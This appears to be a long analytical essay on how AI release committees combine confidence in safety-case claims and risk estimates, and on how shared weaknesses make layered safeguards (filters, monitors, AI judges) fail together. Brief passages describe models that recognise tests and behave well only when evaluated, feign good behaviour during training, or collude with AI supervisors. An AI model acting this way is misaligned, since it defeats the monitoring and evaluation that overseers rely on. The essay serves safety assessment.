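### Why a more thorough case scores lower

Under both calculations, adding a claim lowers the score unless the claim is certain. Ten independent claims at 99% give about 90%. If the developer replaces each with three narrower claims, also at 99%, the score falls to 74%. The longer case scores lower even though it is probably easier for reviewers to check.

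A committee that required a minimum score would therefore reward developers for leaving out assumptions. By contrast, splitting a harm category makes a veto rule on risks easier to pass.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. For more critical software, developers write both general and detailed requirements. They check the program against the detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against the general ones. For less critical software, they may check the program directly against the general ones. Two small steps should give more confidence than one large step. But if an assessor assigns 97% confidence to every step, the two small steps together get 94%, while the one large step gets 97%.

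The assessor is partly at fault, because a large leap deserves less confidence than a small step. If the assessor gave the leap 90%, the more careful argument would score higher, as it should. The shorter case contains the same doubts, but nobody has written them down. Bloomfield and Rushby addressed this by letting assessors multiply the result by a factor that rewards smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

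### The revision of December 2025

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They write that the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly reflected the structure of the argument. They now separate the logical review from the calculation of doubt, which the old methods combined. The review still requires every subclaim to be true. Assessors then calculate how much of the doubt about the parent claim each subclaim removes. This depends on how the subclaims relate to one another, and Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four cases.

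**Diverse** subclaims give separate reasons for believing the same thing. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but might do so after a fault. They are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, engineers can multiply the doubts:

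doubt in the parent = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ.

Here that is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Under the old product rule it would have fallen to 85.5%.

The gain depends heavily on whether the methods are independent. If engineers are only 49% confident in each of two methods, the formula gives 74%, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. The formula can also count the same knowledge twice. If unreachable code is rare, the engineers might already be 90% sure there is none before they run the static analysis. If they are still 90% sure afterwards, they have learned nothing from the analysis and shouldn't use it to reduce their doubt. Assurance 2.0 includes an earlier check for this, in which assessors compare their confidence in a claim before and after they see the evidence.

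Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% result by the confidence in the side-claim that the methods are sufficiently diverse. If that confidence is 90%, they get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% confidence from testing alone. This is too severe if the only worry is that the methods may not be independent. Even if they were not, testing would still justify 95% confidence, so the combined figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

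**Partitioned** subclaims each deal with a different part of the problem, such as a separate hazard or operating condition. Assessors give each part a weight for its share of the overall concern, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average:

confidence in the parent = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the concern, another for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete gives 89.6%.

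An average makes sense if exactly one of these situations will arise and the conclusion is that the system will cope with it, but not if the conclusion is that the system can cope with all of them. The probability that all three subclaims are true can't be higher than 80%, the confidence in the weakest. A committee that wants to know whether every harm category is within its limit therefore shouldn't average its confidence across the categories.

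Subclaims are **contained** when one removes only doubts that another has already removed. Confidence in the parent is then the highest of the separate confidences, so 95% from testing and 90% from static analysis give 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the calculation gives a safe minimum when engineers have two sources of evidence and can't show that they are independent.

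**Cumulative** subclaims describe successive steps that must all succeed. The calculation is

*c*₁ × (*c*₂ given that claim 1 is true) × (*c*₃ given that claims 1 and 2 are true),

and so on for further steps. The seven-day promise belongs here, because the developer can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculate it from the three confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% and get 21.8%. They leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 17%. They read the original estimates as already conditional on the earlier steps, which makes the product exact in this case. So the revised method doesn't rescue the argument that Barrett and colleagues tested.

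The assumed relationship between subclaims can affect the result more than the confidences themselves. The table applies each calculation to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, using figures from Bloomfield and Rushby.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independent (product) | 61.2% |
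| Cumulative, with the second at 89% and the third at 95% once the earlier ones are true | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse and independent | 99.7% |

A developer who wants a high score has an incentive to call the subclaims diverse, so reviewers need to examine that choice as closely as they examine the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several calculations to see how much the answer changes, and looking further if the difference is large.

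For more complicated relationships, they recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of the factors with a table of conditional probabilities for each. In their example, which uses invented figures, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the testers' standard for a correct answer may itself be wrong. Requiring a specification that is easy to test reduces this to 13%. A single product of probabilities would not have shown where the weakness was. But the claim tree doesn't contain these relationships, so somebody has to work them out and build each network by hand.

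### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In a 2016 report for NASA, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. By changing the numbers in the inventors' examples, they found that every method could produce implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors had mostly illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records.

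One of their counterexamples has about twenty subclaims, all but one of which are well supported. With many of the methods, the weak claim barely lowers the combined confidence. For instance, the average of nineteen claims at 95% and one at 5% is 90.5%. If the weak claim is that the emergency shutdown works, a committee could approve a system without a working emergency shutdown.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this can't happen in Assurance 2.0. Reviewers would not accept a claim at 5% as true, so the case would fail the logical review and nobody would calculate an average. They say the same of examples in which supporting evidence outweighs contrary evidence, because the developer has to deal with the contrary evidence first.

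Splitting a claim can also raise the average, even when the evidence stays the same. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer replaces the stronger one with ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this counterexample contrived. They argue that if a developer divides one set of tests into ten, each part provides less evidence and deserves less confidence. That is true of tests, but the ten claims might instead cover ten parts of a system that each deserve 95%. Fixing the weights by importance is a better protection. If the ten claims together keep the original claim's half of the weight, the average stays at 72.5%, though somebody still has to choose the weights.

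In the third example, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated two hazards and their list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway took a method based on a belief network and varied only the confidence that the list is complete. At 99.9%, confidence in the system's safety was 90.0%. At 0.01%, when the list was almost certainly missing something, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply confidence in the list by confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards. If the second figure is 90%, the results are 89.9% for the list that is almost certainly complete and 0.009% for the one that almost certainly isn't. Their logical review would have rejected the latter case anyway.

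The reply works well against extreme numbers but is less convincing for a claim at 70% or 80%, which reviewers might or might not accept as true. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be and leaves practitioners to choose one for each system. The 2025 revision also relies on worked examples, so it doesn't answer the complaint about testing.

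### The lottery and the preface

Even a high threshold for each claim doesn't solve the problem. In 1961, Henry Kyburg described what became known as the lottery paradox. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and you accept any claim that is at least 99% probable. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which you know to be false.

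Adding the doubts gives the right answer here. A thousand doubts of 0.1% add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum probability that every claim holds is 0. That is also the true probability, because no two of the claims can be false together. Multiplying the claims' probabilities would give about 37%, which is wrong because the claims are not independent. Each ticket that loses makes the others slightly more likely to win.

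David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is closer to a safety case. An author has checked and believes every statement in a long book, but admits in the preface that the book must still contain some mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, although the statements and the admission can't all be true. If the book has 500 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is below 1%.

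The usual lesson is that accepting each claim above some threshold does not justify accepting all of them together. If reviewers have a confidence of at least *t* in each of *n* claims, this guarantees only that the probability of all *n* being true is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 99%, this lower bound is 93% for seven claims and 0 for a hundred. If the hundred claims are independent and each is exactly at the threshold, the probability that all are true is about 37%.

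In Assurance 2.0's logical review, reviewers accept claims that pass a threshold and then reason as if they were true, which lets doubt accumulate unnoticed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence afterwards because they recognise that the result is not certain. But the calculation has to suit a conclusion that depends on every claim being true. If a hundred equally weighted claims each have 99% confidence, the average is also 99%, even though at least one claim is probably false. A committee that looked only at the average would not learn this.

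## What do weighted and holistic judgements add, and how reliable are they?

Assessors can take a weighted average of risks as well as of confidences. The committee gives each harm category a weight, multiplies the category's residual risk by it and adds up the results. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of category *i*, the system's score is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

and the committee releases the system if the score is no higher than a chosen ceiling. This is the weighted rule. The 2% limit on total risk is its simplest form, in which every weight is 1.

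Weights set the rate at which one risk can be traded for another. If biological misuse has a weight of 10 and cyber misuse a weight of 3, a developer can offset an extra 0.3 percentage points of biological risk by removing one percentage point of cyber risk.

### Expected harm

The most natural weights are the severities of the harms. If severe harm in category *i* would kill *s*ᵢ people on average, the sum of *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ over all categories is the expected number of deaths, that is, the average over many releases with the same risks. Expected harm is therefore a special case of the weighted rule.

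Suppose the release committee expects 10,000 deaths from severe biological misuse, 3,000 from cyber misuse and 2,000 from each of the other two harms. These figures, like the risks, are invented. The weights, in thousands of deaths, are 10, 3, 2 and 2.

| Harm category | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 10 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 10 × 1.2 = 12.0 |
| Cyber misuse | 3 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
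| Unsanctioned action by an AI agent | 2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Theft of model weights | 2 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Total | | 6.7 | 12.7 |

Because the risks are percentages, the totals correspond to 67 expected deaths for A and 127 for B. B had the better score with equal weights, at 1.5 against A's 2.1, so changing only the weights reversed the ranking.

The committee may not need to agree on exact weights. If it keeps the other three severities fixed, A and B have the same score when biological misuse has a weight of 4. So the members only have to decide whether a severe biological attack would kill more or fewer than 4,000 people on average. They would still need a new ceiling, because they can't use a 2% limit on the unweighted total to judge whether 67 expected deaths are acceptable.

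Expected harms add up exactly even if the harms tend to occur together, as long as one harm doesn't make another more severe. But if harms can occur together, the probability that at least one occurs is less than the sum of their individual probabilities.

But severities can be as hard to estimate as probabilities. Suppose a severe biological attack would kill 1,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and a million in the remaining case. The average is 10,990 deaths, more than 90% of which come from the extreme case. An assessor who considers only the typical attack would use a weight of 1 instead of about 11, which is enough to make B look safer than A.

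A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths also has the same expected harm as ten certain deaths. Many people would consider the possible disaster worse, for example because a society recovers more easily from small losses. A committee that shares this view can give the largest harms more weight, but the score then no longer measures expected deaths, and someone has to justify the extra weight.

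### Why ratings can't simply be added

Committees often have ratings instead of percentages. If they convert the ratings to numbers and add them up, which system appears safer can depend on the numbers they choose. Suppose assessors score low as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and critical as 4. A system with four medium ratings scores 8, and a system with one critical and three low ratings scores 7, so the second appears safer. If they use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, the totals are 40 and 1,003, and the first appears much safer. Both scales keep the ratings in the right order, and assessors can't tell from the ratings alone which scale is correct.

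A rating of "medium" can be used in a weighted sum only if it stands for a definite quantity, such as a risk of about 0.5%. Even then, the sum leaves out any differences between risks rated "medium".

Similar problems affect risk matrices, which are tables that assign a priority level to each combination of frequency and severity ratings. The aviation grid that Clymer and colleagues recommend as a model is a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that organisations used these matrices to assess risks in areas as varied as terrorism and highway construction, although there was little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions.

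A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has probability bands of 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, and a severity band of 100 to 1,000 deaths. A 0.9% chance of 900 deaths falls in the lower probability band, and a 1.1% chance of 110 deaths falls in the higher one. Both are in the same severity band, so the matrix gives the second risk a priority at least as high as the first, even though the first has 8.1 expected deaths and the second only 1.2. Cox's own example, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats, concerns two environmental hazards from leaking fuel under an American military standard.

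Such mistakes may not be rare. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, reports Cox's finding that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Talbot still finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and directing attention to the highest priorities. These are reasonable grounds for using a matrix to start a discussion, but a committee deciding on a release needs to know whether the total risk is tolerable, and a matrix can't provide a total.

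### What a committee can consider without a formula

When committee members make a holistic judgement, they may use numbers, including a weighted score, but no formula determines the answer.

Holistic judgements can take account of the quality of the evidence. System A's 0.2% risk of biological misuse might come from a long trial with trained biologists, or from a short questionnaire that the model recognised as a test. A score that includes only the 0.2% is the same in both cases. The committee can also consider the context, for instance that the first customers will all be hospitals with their own security staff.

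Assessors can put some of this doubt into a formula. Suppose they are 70% confident in the estimate of 0.2%, and think the risk would be 3% if the reasoning behind it were wrong. A's overall risk of biological misuse is then 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.04%. This raises A's severity-weighted score from 6.7 to 15.1, which makes B the safer system again. Doubts about evidence are therefore not in themselves a reason to abandon formulas, although a committee may understand a doubt well and still not know what number to give it.

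The case for holistic judgement is stronger for facts that nobody foresaw when choosing the categories. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) returns to an earlier example from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist. A formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stick to the formula. Similarly, a release committee might learn just before it meets that the company hosting the output filter has gone out of business, which the harm categories probably don't cover.

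This matters more for AI than for most technologies because AI hazard lists are so incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby write that even in aviation, software tools can automate some checks, but finding hazards still takes human skill and experience.

A committee that is free to consider facts a formula would leave out can also be inconsistent. The same members may weigh a weak cyber test heavily in March and hardly mention a similar one in June. Because they never stated any weights, nobody can tell whether they had a good reason for the change. Two members may also agree on the verdict while disagreeing about the trade-offs behind it.

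Holistic judgement is also easily swayed by pressure. If a company has announced a launch date, members who want to approve the system can emphasise something reassuring from a file of several hundred pages. Under a weighted or veto rule, they would have to change a figure, which leaves a record. Some procedures require assessors to judge each component before forming an overall view, partly to reduce this danger.

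### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have been comparing formulas with holistic judgement for almost a century. They usually call formulas "mechanical" or "statistical" and holistic judgement "clinical", because many of the people making the judgements were clinicians. In a typical study, experts and a formula predict the same outcomes, and researchers later check which predictions were more accurate.

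Grove and Meehl describe a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess used 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting which would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

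A 1941 study is closer to a release committee's situation, because its formula relied heavily on expert opinion. The formula predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists rated 30 items, some of them quite speculative judgements of character, and the researcher based the weights on previous studies instead of fitting them to the patients' outcomes. Among patients who went into remission, the formula predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the formula was correct for 85% and the psychiatrists for 49%. The psychiatrists apparently noticed useful information about their patients but combined it badly.

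Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found the formula at least as accurate as the experts in all but one study, and that study later turned out to be a draw.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined the results of studies of health and behaviour published since the 1920s. Mechanical predictions, which are made by formula, were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. Grove and Meehl, who describe the same project, count 136 studies and 617 comparisons. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a difference at least as large as that between 60% and 50% accuracy.

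The experts in these studies always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. Experience and professional training made little difference to the result. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight exceptions, and attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information.

They also argue that draws between formulas and human judgement should count in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. That makes sense for a clinic that sees thousands of patients. But when a company is deciding whether to release a powerful AI model, a few more meetings cost very little compared with the possible harm, so a draw gives no reason to prefer either method.

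In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) analysed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and later results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Holistic judgement |
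|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The correction is necessary because researchers often choose a formula's weights to fit one group of people. Some of that fit is due to chance, so the formula does worse with new people. Kuncel and colleagues think the true value for a formula in regular use lies between the two columns, since an employer can refine the weights as more results come in. Under the strictest correction, the formulas lose their advantage for two of the five outcomes, but on average they are never worse than the experts.

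Individual samples vary more. In a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, the teaching staff's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later success, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that the number of studies is modest and that unpublished results might change the findings, although they suspect that publication bias has, if anything, made formulas look better.

### Why the experts lose

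Kuncel and colleagues explain the results with a method that separates an expert's average weights from the variations around them. Researchers ask an expert to judge many cases, calculate which weights best reproduce the judgements, and then use those weights to judge the cases again. The resulting formula applies the expert's average weights consistently, and it usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does.

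If the variations reflected real insight into particular cases, removing them would make the predictions worse. Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' insights usually add little or nothing to a simple formula's predictions.

Grove and Meehl use similar reasoning about broken legs. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 1,000 people and disagree about 100 of them. They are equally accurate on the other 900, so if the expert is no more accurate overall, the expert was right in at most 50 of the 100 disagreements. Experts remember the disagreements in which they were right, but tend to forget the others.

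But this doesn't show that deliberate exceptions are usually wrong. The 100 disagreements include cases where the expert noticed something special and others where the expert was merely inconsistent. Grove and Meehl admit that good exceptions might be mixed in with a larger number of careless ones, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two. They suggest that experts should overrule a formula only for a very clear reason. A broken leg is a clear reason to overrule a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify and everyone agrees about its effect.

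Accuracy is also not the only consideration, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a formula's result supports release, but a committee is considering whether to hold the system back. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, holding the system back is worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing a disaster is above about 1%, so the committee's objections could be worth acting on even if nearly all of them were wrong.

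### Does this apply to AI releases?

These findings come from parole boards, hospitals, employers and universities. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts Meehl's result but points out that it applies when there are only a few possible outcomes, the information is machine-readable, and researchers evaluate predictions only on average.

Formulas unsurprisingly do well under those conditions. If 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend, an assessor who knows only the record will be right most often by predicting that none of them will reoffend. An expert can match this simple rule but can't beat it in the long run without further information and the ability to use it well.

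The condition about machine-readable information is probably the least serious obstacle for AI. Grove and Meehl argue that assessors can encode anything they can write down, and the electroshock formula worked with psychiatrists' impressions. A release committee could likewise ask specialists to rate the strength of each test and enter the ratings, provided the committee defined what each number meant.

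Relying on averages is a greater difficulty, because the makers of the most capable AI models release only a few each year and one disaster could outweigh every other result. Burgess had 3,000 prisoners to learn from. Over 50 releases, a company would have about a 60% chance of no catastrophe if each release carried an independent 1% risk, and about a 95% chance if each carried a 0.1% risk. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is right. Ruling out the 1% figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and by then the early models would be long out of date.

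No release committee has a formula whose weights anyone has checked against catastrophes. Clinicians told Meehl for decades that they had no suitable formula either. He and Grove replied that a clinic could build one by pooling its experts' opinions, and that the formula would almost certainly do as well as the experts. Kuncel and colleagues similarly advise employers with few applicants to take the weights from published research or from several experts. A release committee couldn't check its formula as a clinic can after a few hundred patients, so the formula would remain a statement of opinion, although it would apply that opinion consistently.

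Researchers who study clinical and hiring decisions also rely on a finding that exact weights matter little. According to Grove and Meehl, predictions made with equal or even randomly rearranged weights are often remarkably accurate. This tends to hold when high scores on one item go with high scores on the others, as when students with good grades also have good test scores. But System B is worse than System A on biological misuse and better on everything else. In such cases the verdict depends on the weights, as the severity calculation showed.

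AI systems also change much faster than the jobs for which hiring formulas are designed. Kuncel and colleagues reject the worry that changing jobs will make a hiring formula obsolete, since the main dimensions of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. But a formula designed for chatbots might leave out most of what matters for agents that run for days and use other software. A committee assessing AI systems would encounter decisive facts missing from its formula far more often than a parole board does.

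The finding about inconsistency is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people combine information and appears across many professions. A company could test this without waiting for a disaster by giving the same safety case to two separate panels, or giving a panel an old case with the names changed, and seeing how often the verdicts differ. If they often do, averaging the judgements of several independent assessors should help, though it can't remove an error they all share. Kuncel and colleagues expect averaging to improve holistic predictions more than their other suggestions would, because it cancels out part of the random variation.

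Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that experts dealing with rare and complicated jobs should make specific, checkable predictions. Release committees could make such predictions about events that are more common than catastrophes, such as whether outside testers will get past the output filter within a month, or how many serious incidents users will report in the first quarter. A poor record would be a reason to distrust a committee's judgement, though a good record would not prove that the committee can recognise a catastrophic risk.

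### Numbers and doubts before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Bloomfield and Rushby use the launch decision as an example of the danger of trusting precise numbers that nobody has justified. Engineers were seriously worried that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, would not work properly in the cold. Managers relied instead on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty and ignored the probability of catastrophic failure.

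A better formula would not have helped while the inputs were wrong. A seal failure with an estimated probability close to zero adds almost nothing to a weighted total, even if its weight is very large. In Assurance 2.0's terms, the engineers' worry was a defeater of the claim that the seals would hold. A reviewer applying the logical standard would have withheld approval until somebody answered that worry, even if nobody could quantify it.

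The case is weaker evidence for holistic judgement than it may seem. The managers could have given the engineers' concerns more importance than the estimates, but chose not to. Deciding which evidence to believe is itself a holistic judgement, and theirs was bad. A committee that stops using numbers still has to make that judgement.

Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Advisers had said the plan had a "fair chance", and people understood the phrase differently, which contributed to the failure. A numerical range might have helped in both cases. It would have given "fair chance" a definite meaning, and a wide range for seal failure in cold weather would have included the engineers' doubts in the figures the managers were using.

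## How do shared weaknesses between safeguards change the combined risk?

Each joint in Challenger's booster rockets had two O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Cold weather stiffened the rubber in both, so the backup was least reliable when the first was most likely to fail. AI developers also rely on backups. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. When several such layers guard against the same harm, it happens only if all of them fail.

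If safeguard layers fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. If they share weaknesses and tend to fail together, the true risk is higher than that product. Risks from different harm categories add up instead, because a single severe harm is enough for a disaster.

### Three layers that each miss one case in ten

Suppose refusal training, an output filter and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those requests.

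Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, which defeats all three layers at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and call the share of failures it accounts for the beta factor, β. If each of *n* layers misses a proportion *p* of cases, the combined miss rate is approximately

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the shared cause defeats every layer, and the second is the chance that all the layers fail for separate reasons. Here they are 1% and 0.07%, so the combined rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. Because almost all of it comes from the shared cause, a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, whereas halving β would cut the rate to about 0.6%.

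Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each of three layers misses 55% of the hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the rest, which is 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently on each case, all three miss 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7% of cases.

Even if assessors know nothing about dependence, they can still put an upper limit on the combined miss rate, as they could with the sum of doubts. It can't exceed the best layer's miss rate, because every case that gets past all the layers also gets past the best one.

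| Assumption | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A tenth of failures share one cause | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Some cases are hard for every layer | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Nothing known about dependence | At most 10% | At most 10% |

Assuming that layers fail independently can change the release decision. Suppose the assessors calculated System B's 0.1% risk of cyber misuse by treating three such layers as independent, and the risk is proportional to the share of dangerous requests that get through. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the risk is about 1.1%. B, which already fails the limit on biological misuse, then also fails the 1% limit on cyber misuse. Its total risk rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%, above the committee's ceiling.

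For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula based on the correlation ρ between their failures:

combined miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have correlation ρ, the combined miss rate is 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. A second layer still helps whenever it catches something the first missed, but a less accurate layer may help more if its failures are unrelated to the first layer's. A second layer that independently misses 30% of cases would bring the combined rate down to 3%.

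### What AI safeguards have in common

A developer may build an output filter from the same base model as the system it guards. An input that misleads one is then likely to mislead the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns of this problem with judge models from the same provider. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses because they learned from much of the same text. For example, if an input filter and an output filter both handle an Indian language badly, they will miss many of the same requests, and miss rates from English tests will be a poor guide to how well the filters work for users in India.

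Safeguards can also share weaknesses because the same people design them. A team that hasn't thought of a kind of misuse won't train the model to refuse it, design a filter for it or include it in the tests. Barrett and colleagues consider such blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend that outsiders also look for flaws in the safety case.

If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them but not in use, the filter and the monitor are never tested on the outputs they would have to catch in use. Their measured miss rates may therefore both be too low, even if the two safeguards have no flaw in common.

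Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They asked which of seven general failure modes could undermine each technique. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods turned out to share almost all of their failure modes:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces the outputs that people prefer
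- the same method with an AI system giving the feedback
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

Advances in AI capabilities could undermine human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. Human feedback stops working once people can no longer judge a model's outputs accurately, while the other two could fail if capabilities jump suddenly. All three could also fail if models learn early in training to feign good behaviour. They depend on judging a task being much easier than doing it, and on models applying the lessons of training properly in new situations. None of them reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour in many others. The only failure mode they don't all share is collusion between AI systems, which could undermine AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation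 because both may use AI supervisors.

Some other combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai clearly assign only one failure mode to both, bad generalisation from training, but they don't know whether developers can combine the two techniques in practice.

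Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They identify conditions under which two techniques might both fail, but don't estimate how likely those conditions are or how often both would fail under them. They also leave out monitoring and access controls, which could still work after training has failed.

### How often do models and filters fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different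 companies, so using another company's model as a filter may give less protection as models improve.

Shared errors can affect the evidence for a safeguard as well as the safeguard itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Graders therefore tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

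Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With an average correlation ρ between their errors, *k* judges provide about as much information as

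*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. However many judges with that correlation a developer adds, they will never be worth more than about 2.6. The panel included models such as GPT-4o that newer ones have since replaced, but the findings of Kim and colleagues give little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

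Risk estimates from different models can also share errors. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among typical human forecasters. A committee that asks all three models to estimate a risk therefore gets little more information than it would from one.

Shared weaknesses affect a majority vote differently from a set of layers that can each block a request. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If each model were a filter that could block a request on its own, and a right answer meant catching a harmful request, only 1.6% of harmful requests would get through. However, a mistaken objection from any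 one filter would also block a harmless request.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured layers of this kind, which checked actions that an AI agent proposed, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table gives results for 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

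| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
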